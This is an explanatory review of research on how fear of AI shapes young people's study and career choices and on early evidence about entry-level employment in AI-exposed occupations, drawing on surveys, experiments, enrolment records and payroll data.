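When the estimate allows preferences to differ between people, 10 points of risk correspond to CHF 15,300 a year, about 17% of a typical salary. At that rate, 20 points would correspond to roughly CHF 2,560 a month, three times what the adolescents wanted.

Age explains only a little of this difference. Among the adults, people over 50 wanted about CHF 2,100 a year more than those under 35 to accept 10 points of extra risk, which is small compared with the threefold difference. The different time horizons can't explain it, because a 30% risk spread over ten years is milder than the same risk over five, so adults should have asked for less. The imagined child probably matters more. A 40-year-old has a career to lose and can neither retrain cheaply nor retire, while a 15-year-old hasn't started one.

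The salaries on offer may also have affected the results. The adolescents saw salaries that differed by at most CHF 1,000 a month, while the adults saw differences of up to CHF 55,000 a year. People tend to judge how large a sum is by comparing it with the others they see. The researchers kept the adolescents' range narrow because larger pay gaps had dominated choices in a pilot. Neither study therefore reliably measures people's fear in francs, but both clearly show that people strongly dislike the risk.

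Adults with a university or similar degree wanted less compensation for risk than those with only secondary education, perhaps because they felt better able to cope with change. But respondents wanted more when the imagined child had a university degree, possibly because the child had spent more years preparing for the career. The adult study measures how much people fear replacement, but it didn't vary how much the child would work with AI, so it can't show whether that fear would make them avoid AI.

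### What an invented choice leaves out

The choices in both studies had no real consequences, and people may take more or fewer risks on a questionnaire than in life. But there is some evidence that stated choices match real ones. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a study of call-centre jobs in which a choice experiment and a field experiment gave closely matching results, and another in which students' stated preferences matched their later choices of education and work. The Swiss adolescents were also facing a real decision about training at the time, or had just made one.

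However, call-centre applicants know what it is like to work a particular schedule, whereas no 15-year-old has lived with a 50% chance that an occupation will disappear. The experiment gave pupils a figure for the risk, so it measures how they would react if they knew it. In reality nobody can tell them the true figure for the job they want, so they have to guess, and some may treat heavy AI use as a sign that the job will disappear. The experiment removed that inference as far as it could, so it probably understates how much fear puts pupils off jobs with a lot of AI. Swiss pupils' actual searches for apprenticeships, covered in the next section, are a better test of that.

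Choosing an occupation is also different from using a tool. A pupil who would turn down a job with 70% AI use may still use ChatGPT for homework every evening.

### Reading good and bad news about ChatGPT

An experiment that changes how afraid people are would be a more direct test. Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, came close to one in the first months after ChatGPT's release. He randomly assigned 716 US students, recruited online, to one of two texts drawn from a magazine article. Both opened with the same description of AI's growing abilities. The hopeful version then said that AI would be a powerful tool for many workers and might help the least skilled most. The gloomy version said that AI would destroy well-paid jobs once thought safe from automation and send those workers into lower-paid service jobs.

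Before and after reading, the students estimated the chance that their starting salary would exceed $59,600, the median for US graduates. Estimates fell by an average of about 10% in the gloomy group (for example, from 60% to 54%) and 4% in the hopeful group (from 60% to about 58%). Expected salaries didn't change in either group. Huseynov suggests that students were unsure how changes in the labour market would affect their pay.

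Students were randomly assigned to read gloomy or hopeful news about AI, so the difference in confidence between the two groups is an effect of the texts. The fall in confidence that both groups shared is harder to explain, because no neutral group read about something else. It might come from the reminder that AI exists, from the opening both groups read, or from answering the same question twice within a few minutes. So the evidence supports the claim that gloomy news makes students less confident than hopeful news does, but not the claim that hopeful news about AI also lowers confidence.

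Huseynov also concludes that students outside science and technology reacted more strongly to bad news than to good, while science and technology students didn't. That analysis covers only 476 of the 716 students, because it leaves out everyone whose estimate moved the "wrong" way, such as those who became less confident after reading the hopeful text. Since the hopeful text lowered the average estimate, this excludes many of the students whose reactions most need explaining.

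The students read their texts in 2023, when AI could do far less. A text that sounded gloomy then might now strike computing students as a fair description of their job search. Huseynov also asked only about expectations, not whether the students who read the gloomy text planned to learn AI or avoid it. If he had offered both groups a free AI course afterwards, the share who signed up would have been better evidence of how fear affects AI use than any survey since.

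### Whether anxious people use AI more

Most research on the subject uses questionnaires to measure both anxiety about AI and either use of it or plans to learn it. Researchers report the link as a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to +1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other.

Two studies of Chinese students report positive links. Wu and He (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students*, surveyed 350 undergraduates, and those who were more anxious about AI were more willing to learn it (r = 0.44). The anxiety accounts for about 19% of the differences in willingness. *Between support and substitution* is about Chinese students of Spanish and compares three ways of using AI. Its results and those of two studies with different signs look like this:

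| Who answered | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese undergraduates | Anxiety about AI and intention to learn it | +0.44 |
| Students of Spanish in China | Career anxiety and using AI as a substitute for one's own work | +0.19 |
| Students of Spanish in China | Career anxiety and using AI for help after class | +0.11 |
| Students of Spanish in China | Career anxiety and using AI for help in class | +0.03 (not significant) |
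| Greek secondary pupils | Anxiety about AI and favourable views of AI in school | About zero |
| Nursing students | Anxiety about AI and use of it | −0.19 |

The Greek result comes from *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), which found that pupils worried more about AI replacing workers than about learning to use it. The nursing result comes from *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence*. *The relationship between AI anxiety and academic motivation among university students* found another negative link, in which more anxious students were less motivated to study, but its size isn't comparable.

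The signs are probably mixed because "AI anxiety" covers several fears. Fear that AI will take one's job is a reason to learn it, while fear of not being clever enough to learn it is a reason to avoid it. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (Farooqi, Pu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that separated the two. In that study, anxiety about learning AI went with lower motivation to learn, while anxiety about replacement went with higher motivation from outside rewards, such as a job. A questionnaire that adds both fears into one score could produce a positive, negative or zero correlation, depending on how many questions it devotes to each.

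The nursing study can't help separate the fears. Job replacement was the students' biggest worry, but the paper reports an average score of 25.7 out of a maximum of 25 for that part of the questionnaire, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Wu and He combined their 12 questions about learning, jobs, human contact with AI and social change into a single measure. They also asked how likely students thought AI was to affect their own prospects and skills. That belief correlated with the intention to learn AI (r = 0.49) slightly more strongly than general anxiety about AI did.

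*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 296 Polish students to build a short scale of attitudes to AI as a colleague. Answers to the statements that AI would be useful at work, that firms should use it and that it raised no moral objection went together. Answers to statements that AI didn't threaten the student's job didn't fit with them, and the researchers left those statements out. Whether a student finds AI useful is thus a poor guide to whether that student feels threatened by it. Scores on the remaining statements correlated strongly with how often students used AI (r = 0.57 in the text, though one table prints it with a minus sign). The paper doesn't report how use was related to the fear of losing a job.

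### Why a correlation can't show which came first

The correlation of 0.44 could mean that fear made students want to learn AI, or that students who had already started learning AI became more worried because they had seen what it can do. Wu and He make no claim about cause, since they questioned each student only once.

Qian, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *“Remaining Vigilant” While “Enjoying Prosperity”*, argue that using AI makes employees fear being replaced, and that this fear leads them to learn. They collected 350 questionnaires from employees of Chinese high-tech companies, in three stages between December 2023 and March 2024. Employees who used AI more were more anxious that it would replace them, and those who were more anxious did more to develop new skills.

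Collecting answers in stages makes it less likely that a passing mood explains the link. But nobody assigned the employees to use AI more or less, and companies may have introduced it first in the jobs it could do best. People in those jobs would have had good reason to worry and retrain even if they never used AI themselves. The researchers approached firms through university alumni, and all the firms that agreed to take part already used AI, so the study provides no evidence about people who avoid it altogether.

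A third possibility is that something else causes both fear and learning. An ambitious student may follow news about the job market, worry about it and sign up for an AI course, without the worry causing the sign-up. If ambition correlated at 0.66 with each, fear and learning would correlate at about 0.44 (0.66 × 0.66) even if neither affected the other. A correlation of 0.66 is high for a single trait, but several traits with weaker correlations could together produce the same result.

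The way people answer surveys can also produce a correlation. In Wu and He's data, all seven measures rise together, including anxiety about AI and confidence in one's ability to learn it (r = 0.47). It would be surprising if more anxious students really were more confident. Some students may simply choose high numbers on every question. Wu and He tested for this and thought it unlikely to be a serious problem, but their main test would detect only a bias that accounted for most of the variation in the answers.

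Fear could also affect AI use even where the correlation between them is near zero. It might drive students to learn AI, and learning it might then calm the fear. A single survey would mix frightened students who haven't started with calmer students who have, which could hide fear's effect. The Digital Education Council's finding that proficient faculty felt less threatened fits the idea that learning AI calms fear, but it doesn't show whether the proficiency or the lower sense of threat came first.

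To tell whether fear changes how much people use AI, researchers would have to measure both at least twice in the same people. They could then check whether, among people who used AI equally often in the autumn, those who were more afraid at that point had increased their use more by the spring. *Generative AI-related employment threat, AI optimism, and employment anxiety*, a study of domestic and international students at a Chinese university, found that students who felt more threatened by AI were also more anxious about employment. It leaves open whether a change in how students cope would change their anxiety, a question for studies that follow students over time or test a form of support.

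### What frightened students do with AI

Interviews let people explain why they use or avoid AI, but can't measure how common each response is. Farooqi and colleagues interviewed 25 computer science students at the University of Toronto, recruited through flyers and word of mouth, for 15 minutes each. Many said that worry about jobs had pushed them to use AI tools more or to take AI courses. One had no interest in AI as a field and took AI courses only to keep up with the industry. Others were reluctant to use AI but felt they had to, because classmates who used it could write code faster and might look more employable. One student who had hesitated said, "I want to understand every line of code that I write."

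Fear of AI and fear of rivals had the same effect on these students, as the applicants' game predicts when the skill will be useful in other jobs too. Two students felt no pressure. One thought computing had enough other specialisms, and the other thought AI made too many mistakes to be a threat, an argument that has weakened as AI has improved.

The survey that Farooqi and colleagues ran before the interviews suggests that the fear was milder than some of the quotations imply. Of the 28 students, 23 rated their stress about their careers because of AI at 4 or higher out of 7, but 12 of those chose 4, the midpoint of the scale. The other 11 (39% of all students) scored above it. The average score for having learned new skills because of AI, or wanting to, was slightly higher than the average for stress (4.82 against 4.54), so some students seem to have been learning without being very worried.

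Some of the Toronto students preferred to come up with ideas themselves because they feared that relying on AI for this might make them easier to replace. They still used AI for other tasks, some of them often. A survey of only how often people use AI would count them as users and would not show their caution.

Fear of replacement can also make students use AI more because they have lost hope. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt about AI use among computing students, one student described classmates who had decided they would never get a job and were "going to give up". The student said they used AI more because it was an easy way to avoid the work. This account of other people may be unfair, but if it is right, students who have lost hope could report as many hours with ChatGPT as students training hard for AI jobs.

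The results for the students of Spanish give this account limited support. Students who were more anxious about their careers were somewhat more likely to use AI as a substitute for their own work, and hardly more likely to use it for help with studying. But using AI as a substitute was more closely linked to anxiety about learning (r = 0.32) than to anxiety about careers (r = 0.19). Many of the students who had AI do their work may have doubted that they could do it themselves, whatever they thought of their job prospects.

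## Whether students change what they study because of AI

Many American students say they have considered leaving or avoiding a field because they fear AI will take its jobs, and some say they have done so. Records of what young people search for and enrol in are a better guide to behaviour, and they show a smaller and more uneven shift.

### What students told Gallup

The polling company Gallup surveyed 3,801 US college students between October 2 and 31, 2025, with the Lumina Foundation, which promotes education after high school. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 14% had thought "a great deal" about changing their major because of AI's possible effect on jobs. Another 33% had thought about it "a fair amount", which makes 47%. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* breaks the answers down by type of degree, and GZERO Media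 (2026) gives those for healthcare and the natural sciences:

| Group | Had thought at least a fair amount about changing |
|---|---|
| Men | 60% |
| Women | 38% |
| Associate degree students (usually two years) | 56% |
| Bachelor's degree students | 42% |
| Vocational fields | 71% |
| Technology | 70% |
| Business | 54% |
| Humanities | 54% |
| Engineering | 52% |
| Natural sciences | 36% |
| Healthcare | 34% |

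Sixteen percent of all students said they had already changed what they study because of AI. The share was 26% in vocational fields, 25% in technology, 21% among men and 12% among women. It was 19% among associate degree students and 13% among bachelor's degree students.

Gallup recruited the students from an opt-in online panel, so the exact percentages are doubtful. But any bias would have to differ greatly between subjects to produce a 36-point gap between technology and healthcare students. Choice of subject probably explains part of the gap between men and women, since men more often study technology and women more often study healthcare. That gap doesn't necessarily mean that women mind AI less, because girls objected to it more than boys did in the Swiss choice experiment.

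Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group point out that Gallup asked students whether AI had made them reconsider what they study, but not in which direction. A student who left accounting for nursing to escape AI is counted the same as one who left history for data science to work with it.

The results by field are even harder to interpret because Gallup appears to have grouped students by what they study now. Someone who gave up programming for welding would count as a vocational student. Many young people consider such trades safe from AI, and enrolment in them has risen, according to GZERO Media. The 26% of vocational students who had changed could therefore include many who came to a trade because of AI.

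Students may also credit AI with changes they would have made anyway. A student who failed calculus and read about layoffs at technology firms could sincerely give AI as the reason for leaving computer science.

Younger students reported much less influence. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing education, 79% of the high school students surveyed said generative AI had no influence on their choice to study computing. But the sample may not have included students whom AI had put off the subject.

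Even if all students answered Gallup's survey accurately, enrolment totals could barely change. Suppose 160 of 1,000 students change field because of AI. If 90 of them leave subjects that AI threatens and 70 enter those subjects, enrolment in those subjects falls by only 20.

### Swiss apprenticeship searches before and after ChatGPT

Swiss pupils who choose an apprenticeship make a more binding choice than American students. They train for three or four years in one of about 240 occupations, and much of what they learn is specific to that occupation. *This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) uses daily counts of searches for each occupation in each canton on the national website where most training firms advertise places. Pupils use the site to look for openings in a particular occupation near home, which shows more serious interest than reading about a career. The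 data run from January 1, 2021 to June 30, 2023.

Apprenticeships begin after the summer holidays. Pupils start looking about a year ahead and sign contracts from October or November onwards, with a peak in spring. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, in the middle of the search season. Few people had expected it, so pupils had no reason to change their searches beforehand.

Searches were about 6% lower after that date than before it. But searches drop at Christmas, some occupations are always more popular than others, and the number of school leavers changes from year to year, so the researchers used a regression that gives each month, year and occupation its own normal level. It also adjusts for the day of the week, school and public holidays, and the days when hackers attacked the website. After these adjustments, the fall is about 8%.

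| Occupations | Change in searches after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|
| All | −7.9% |
| Mainly cognitive | −14.2% |
| Cognitive and routine | −18.4% |
| Cognitive and non-routine | −11.8% |
| Mainly manual | −5.4% |
| Manual and routine | −3.0% |
| Manual and non-routine | −6.5% |

Pupils searched less for every type of work, so they didn't simply switch from cognitive to manual occupations. If 40 of every 100 searches had been for cognitive occupations and 60 for manual ones, the falls in the table would leave about 34 and 57. The cognitive share would drop only from 40% to about 38%.

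The pattern across occupations fits ChatGPT as the cause, since in early 2023 a chatbot could write a decent letter but often got sums wrong. Searches fell by 15% for occupations with the highest requirements in the local language and by 5% for those in the two lowest quarters. For maths the order was reversed, with falls of 13% for the lowest requirements and 6% for the highest. Pupils would have less reason to feel safe in mathematical work now.

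Goller and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation as if ChatGPT had come out in each of the weeks before November 30. If searches had already been falling, these tests would have shown declines too, but the estimates were close to zero. After the real launch, searches fell immediately, and the drop grew over the first weeks. Firms didn't advertise significantly fewer places, and adjusting for the number of vacancies left the estimated drop at about 8%.

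The placebo test rules out a decline that began earlier, but not another cause that began the same winter. Researchers would normally check for one by comparing the pupils with others who didn't have ChatGPT, but it became available to everybody on the same day. Manual occupations are a poor comparison group because pupils may have become unsure about those too, as Goller and colleagues acknowledge. If something unrelated caused the whole 5% fall in searches for manual work, it may have lowered searches for cognitive work by as much. ChatGPT's effect on searches for cognitive occupations would then be about 9 points rather than 14.

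Another doubt is that the paper doesn't specify whether it adjusts for calendar years or school years. With calendar years, all of 2023 comes after the launch, so the normal level for 2023 would absorb any lasting effect on that year's searches. The 8% would then be based almost entirely on December 2022, compared with the other months of 2022 and the same months of 2021. With school years, it would be based on seven months. The choice matters for the claim that the effect lasted, because the week-by-week results cover only ten weeks.

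A fall in searches also does not show that fewer pupils signed contracts. It could mean that fewer pupils were looking or that each looked less often. Searches may still matter, because two of the three researchers had earlier found that extra interest in an occupation led to more signed contracts the following year. The figures here come from the working paper, which the three later published in a journal as *This time it's different* (2025).

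### What American students enrol in

American colleges report enrolment by major to the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit whose records cover 97% of students at degree-granting institutions. Computing has fallen sharply. Rumage (2026), in *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*, puts the drop in 2025–26 at 8.1%, the largest for any major. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), released on October 29, shows a faster fall a year later:

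| Change from fall 2025 to fall 2026 | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates, two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Total undergraduate enrolment grew by 0.6%, so the decline in computing wasn't caused by fewer people going to college. If Rumage's figure and the four-year figure describe the same kind of student, computing enrolment is now about a fifth below its level two years ago (0.919 × 0.876 ≈ 0.81).

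It is harder to establish whether students are avoiding fields exposed to AI in general, and two analyses of the Clearinghouse's data reached opposite headline conclusions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, reports one by Goldman Sachs economists, who found that computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10% of their students in 2025–26, while healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. They found no significant link between AI risk and enrolment before 2024–25.

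The Goldman economists scored each major by the average risk that AI would automate the jobs its recent graduates held. If 60% of a major's graduates worked in jobs with a risk score of 0.5 and 40% in jobs with a score of 0.2, the major would score 0.38. Computing and statistics scored near the top, and nursing, pharmacy and education near the bottom.

The drop in computing is much larger than the average for majors whose graduates face both high AI risk and weak job growth. That average is a fall of just over 1%, according to Goldman's note, which Durden (2026) quotes in *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption*.

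Eckhardt and Goldschlag, by contrast, found that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Their figures include the fall in computing, which growth in engineering and other exposed degrees more than made up for. The two analyses differ in these ways:

| | Goldman Sachs | Eckhardt and Goldschlag |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Undergraduates on four-year programmes | All undergraduates |
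| Period | Yearly changes since 2020 | 2017 to 2025, and 2024 to 2025 |
| Score | Risk that AI automates the job | Share of tasks AI could do or speed up |
| Jobs used for the score | Those graduates held in 2022–24 | Those graduates held in 2009–19 |
| Categories | More than 180 majors | 39 groups of degrees |
| Engineering | Lower risk | Highly exposed |

The dates explain part of the disagreement. Most of the period from 2017 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, so an 8% rise over those years could include a recent fall and provides little evidence about AI. The change from 2024 to 2025 is more relevant, and enrolment in the highly exposed degrees rose only slightly that year.

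Whether engineering counts as exposed explains most of the rest. Suppose computing and engineering have 100 students each, and eight move from computing to engineering. Enrolment in exposed fields hasn't changed if both fields count as exposed, but if engineering counts as safe, eight students have moved from a risky field to a safe one. Goldman's definition suits the question of fear better, because a student afraid of displacement cares whether AI will replace engineers, not whether it will speed up their calculations. But automation risk is harder to judge than exposure, so Goldman's ranking depends more on guesses about the future.

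Eckhardt and Goldschlag's figures for the latest year give Goldman's view some support. Across their 39 groups, a degree with an exposure score 0.1 higher grew about 1.7 percentage points less from 2024 to 2025. The estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, since the data are consistent with anything from 3.5 points less growth to 0.1 points more. Eckhardt and Goldschlag doubt the next year's data will show movement away from exposed degrees. The fall of more than 12% in computing is evidence against that prediction, but a test of it also has to include engineering and business.

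Neither analysis shows why students moved. According to Higher Ed Dive, Matthew Holsapple, the Clearinghouse's senior director of research, said his organisation hadn't asked students about their motives. He assumes they have seen the news about layoffs at technology firms. Those layoffs could drive students away whether or not AI caused them. Goldman's economists found the decline concentrated in majors with weak job growth as well as high AI risk, so some students may have been reacting to their older friends' failed job searches. The next section discusses whether AI weakened hiring.

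Fewer international students are another cause, especially in graduate programmes. KQED reports that Holsapple named both AI and the drop in international students after US policies disrupted student visas. That drop probably explains little of the 12.3% fall at two-year colleges, where few computing students are likely to come from abroad.

Some of the fall in computing enrollment comes from students who left college altogether, rather than switching to a field they thought safer. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0% of the bachelor's students who started computer science in fall 2024 were still in college a year later, the lowest share among the ten largest fields. Engineering had the highest, at 93.1%.

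Fear of AI doesn't always push students away from it. Rumage describes students leaving the traditional computer science degree, some for engineering, which they think is harder to automate, and others for specialised AI degrees.

The enrolment figures match Gallup's survey in only some fields. Technology students were among the most likely to have reconsidered their field, and computing enrolment fell. Healthcare students were the least likely, and enrolment in health programmes grew. But engineering enrolment also grew, even though more than half of engineering students had reconsidered. Thinking about leaving a field is therefore a poor guide to whether its enrolment will fall.

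### The students who avoided radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, have already faced a similar scare. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

Such fears have put some medical students off radiology. Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee asked students at 32 US medical schools how they would rank radiology with and without AI. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology*, they report that, because of AI, one-sixth of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first did not. Ridley reports in *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* that researchers who surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools also found that AI was discouraging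 some from the field.

Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* describes the American figure as one in six US medical students, but it is one in six of those who would otherwise have chosen radiology first. If 10% of students would have done so, a sixth of them is less than 2% of all students. The figure also depends on students knowing what they would have chosen without AI.

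Health Imaging's *Concerns about the future of AI are deterring students from pursuing radiology* describes one class that answered the same survey twice. The share who expected new technology to limit job prospects in radiology rose from 50% in 2017 to 71% in 2021.

Radiology jobs did not become scarce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction was only about image analysis.

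Demand for radiologists grew for several reasons. The population aged and more Americans gained health insurance. AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce, so doctors ordered more of them. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Radiologists also do work besides reading scans, such as advising other doctors and performing procedures. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

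Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that exaggerated talk about AI could put off medical students and worsen the shortage. So far such talk has had little effect on the number of new radiologists, because the number of training places sets the limit. In 2026, 1,741 people applied for the 1,083 diagnostic radiology places that start in the second year after medical school, and programmes filled 1,066 of them, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026). *Match Day 2026* (2026), by the radiology technology vendor RT Medical, reports that the number of applicants has fallen 14% since its 2023 peak, leaving about 1.6 applicants per place, down from about two.

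The forecast therefore mostly harmed the students who stayed away. Someone who decided against radiology in 2017 would have finished five or six years of training around 2023, when the profession was short of staff. Some will have been happier in another specialty, and none could have known about the shortage in advance.

The failed forecast about radiology is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about whole occupations, but it may not be a good guide to programming. No insurer requires a licensed person to approve code, and AI can now do far more of a programmer's work than it could do of a radiologist's in 2016. People also cite radiology because its forecast failed, so a fairer test would count how many of the occupations that experts thought doomed in 2016 have shrunk.

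Fear of AI among would-be radiologists seems to have eased but not disappeared. RT Medical describes a newer survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, in which 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty and 57% reported a slight or moderate influence. Among those interested in radiology, 91% said AI had influenced their thinking. AI may have made the field more appealing to some of them, so not all of the 91% necessarily had doubts.

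### Experiments that give students information about AI

Surveys and enrolment data can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed after 2022. In 2026, three research teams registered experiments that could do this by giving randomly chosen groups of students different information and comparing their choices. Registering an experiment means publishing the plan before the results are in, which makes it harder to report only favourable outcomes.

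Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, planned to question about 1,500 Chinese pupils in 40 classrooms. Half the classrooms were to read how AI may affect jobs and majors, and the others general advice on choosing a major. The main measure is whether pupils change the category of major they intend to choose. Like Gallup's question, this measure does not distinguish moves towards AI from moves away from it, although pupils also rate how far AI threatens or helps their chosen field. The researchers assign whole classrooms, and classmates tend to think alike, so if 5% of the variation in answers lies between classrooms, 1,500 pupils would give about as much information as 530 assigned individually.

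The Danish experiment addresses the ambiguity of exposure scores. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, are inviting more than 100,000 people who have recently finished high school or are about to. Each participant names two fields they are considering, such as gardening and economics. Half read that exposure to AI may improve job opportunities, and half that it may worsen them. Separately, half learn what share of the tasks in each of their two fields AI can already do by itself.

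If participants who learn that economics is highly exposed to AI turn to gardening only when they have also read the gloomy account, that would show that students don't treat exposure as bad in itself. It would also help explain why many still choose exposed degrees. If the figures put people off whichever account they read, students are treating exposure as a forecast of job loss. As in Huseynov's study of salary expectations, no group reads a neutral account, so the experiment can't show how much each account affects people by itself. Cullen et al. hope to link the answers to records of applications and enrolment, which would show whether changed preferences last until students apply.

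In all three experiments, students in every group will already have heard plenty about AI elsewhere, so the results will measure the effect of extra information. They can't show how much of the fall in American computing enrolment is due to AI.

Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to follow students for longest. They aim to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large US state university. Half will explore a ranking of occupations by exposure to AI and discuss it with a chatbot. The others will see the same occupations in alphabetical order and use a chatbot that gives ordinary careers advice. The researchers will then check university records for the courses and majors students choose. If 16% of the second group change major, the study has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points between the groups.

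The team will also link the students to their later jobs, with an end date of 2036. If the students who were shown the ranking move out of fields exposed to AI and end up with worse jobs than the others, the ranking will have misled them, much as Hinton's forecast misled would-be radiologists.

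## Whether young workers have lost jobs to AI so far

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used a sample of its records up to June 2026 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the whole economy. How much of the young workers' gap AI caused is still in dispute.

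### How the payroll study works

Payroll records list everyone a firm pays each month, with their age, job title and base salary. The three economists kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm switching its payroll to ADP wouldn't be counted as new hiring. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

They matched each job title to an occupation and each occupation to a published AI exposure score. About 30% of the titles were missing, and where possible they filled the gap with the same worker's title from another month. Then they sorted the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers rank high, for example, and home health aides low. Finally they split the workers by age and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. With that level set at 100,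 the results for June 2026 are:

| Workers | Employment in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | about 89 |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | about 110 |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed groups | about 110 |
| All workers in the most exposed group | about 104 |
| All workers | about 106 |

If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with those in other occupations, their figure would be 110. It is 89, which is 19% lower (1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19). Only about half of the 21-point difference is an actual fall, and the rest is growth that did not happen in exposed occupations.

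Comparing young workers with older ones helps test whether AI is the cause. If demand for accounting had collapsed for reasons unrelated to AI, accountants in their forties should have suffered too. The comparison is less useful for ruling out other causes that stop firms from hiring, because these hurt a 22-year-old looking for work more than a 45-year-old who already has a job.

The 19% is how far employment in the most exposed groups has fallen behind employment in the others, not the share of young workers who are out of work. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in all. Some people who would once have become junior analysts are presumably working in warehouses or hospitals instead, which widens the gap by both lowering employment in the exposed groups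 and raising it in the others. If 10 workers moved from an exposed group of 100 to an unexposed group of 100, the groups would have 90 and 110 workers. The exposed group would be 18% behind, although nobody had lost work.

A total of 98 is still poor for young workers, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% don't form a trend

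News reports and earlier versions of the study gave a gap of 13%, then 16%. The economists measured those two figures differently from the 19%, so the three together don't show that the gap has grown by half in a year.

The 13% (with data to July 2025) and the 16% (with data to autumn 2025) came from a regression that compares workers within the same firm. If a software company cuts jobs throughout the company because its sales fell, the regression doesn't count that as an effect of exposure. It counts only how much more the company cut young workers in exposed jobs than its other young workers. The 19% is a simple comparison of totals, without that adjustment. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points.

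The within-firm estimates have become less secure. For the 2026 revision, the economists improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, and some of the results changed a good deal. The appendix gives these in log points, which are close to percentages:

| Within-firm estimate for ages 22–25 | Most exposed group | Second most exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11.7 | −10.5 |
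| Data to June 2026, same rules for including firms | −5.3* | −12.8 |
| Data to June 2026, looser rules | −6.8 | −11.3 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The most exposed group, where the effect of AI should be largest, now shows a smaller decline than the next most exposed group. The data and the methods changed together, so this doesn't show that the true gap has shrunk. But the 13% figure should now be less persuasive to anyone who trusted it because it compared workers at the same firm.

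### Fewer openings rather than more dismissals

Employment of young people can fall because firms dismiss more of them or hire fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm who hadn't been there the month before, and a separation whenever one disappeared. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen at every age. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. The hiring rate fell more in the most exposed occupations.

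This fits the earlier argument that firms find it easier to leave posts empty than to dismiss people. It also means few of the affected workers can point to a job they lost. Dismissals may still play a part in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

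Young workers' employment also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on what people ask its model Claude to do, separating requests that hand over a task from requests to work on it together. In occupations where the share of requests handing over a task was one standard deviation higher, employment was about 10% lower at ages 22 to 25 and 4% lower at 26 to 30. The link was weaker still among older workers. Greater use of AI as a collaborator didn't go with lower employment at any age, and among people in their forties it went with slightly higher employment. This is the best evidence in the study that AI itself is involved, since it is hard to see why interest rates or the end of the pandemic would reduce young workers' employment more in occupations where people hand more tasks to Claude.

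Base salaries grew at similar rates in exposed and unexposed occupations, although the records don't include bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed jobs.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut back. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners. These changes could cause a slump in entry-level office jobs even without AI.

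Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the explanations by adjusting for them. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using firms they could follow back to 2018:

| What the economists adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | 15.2 points |
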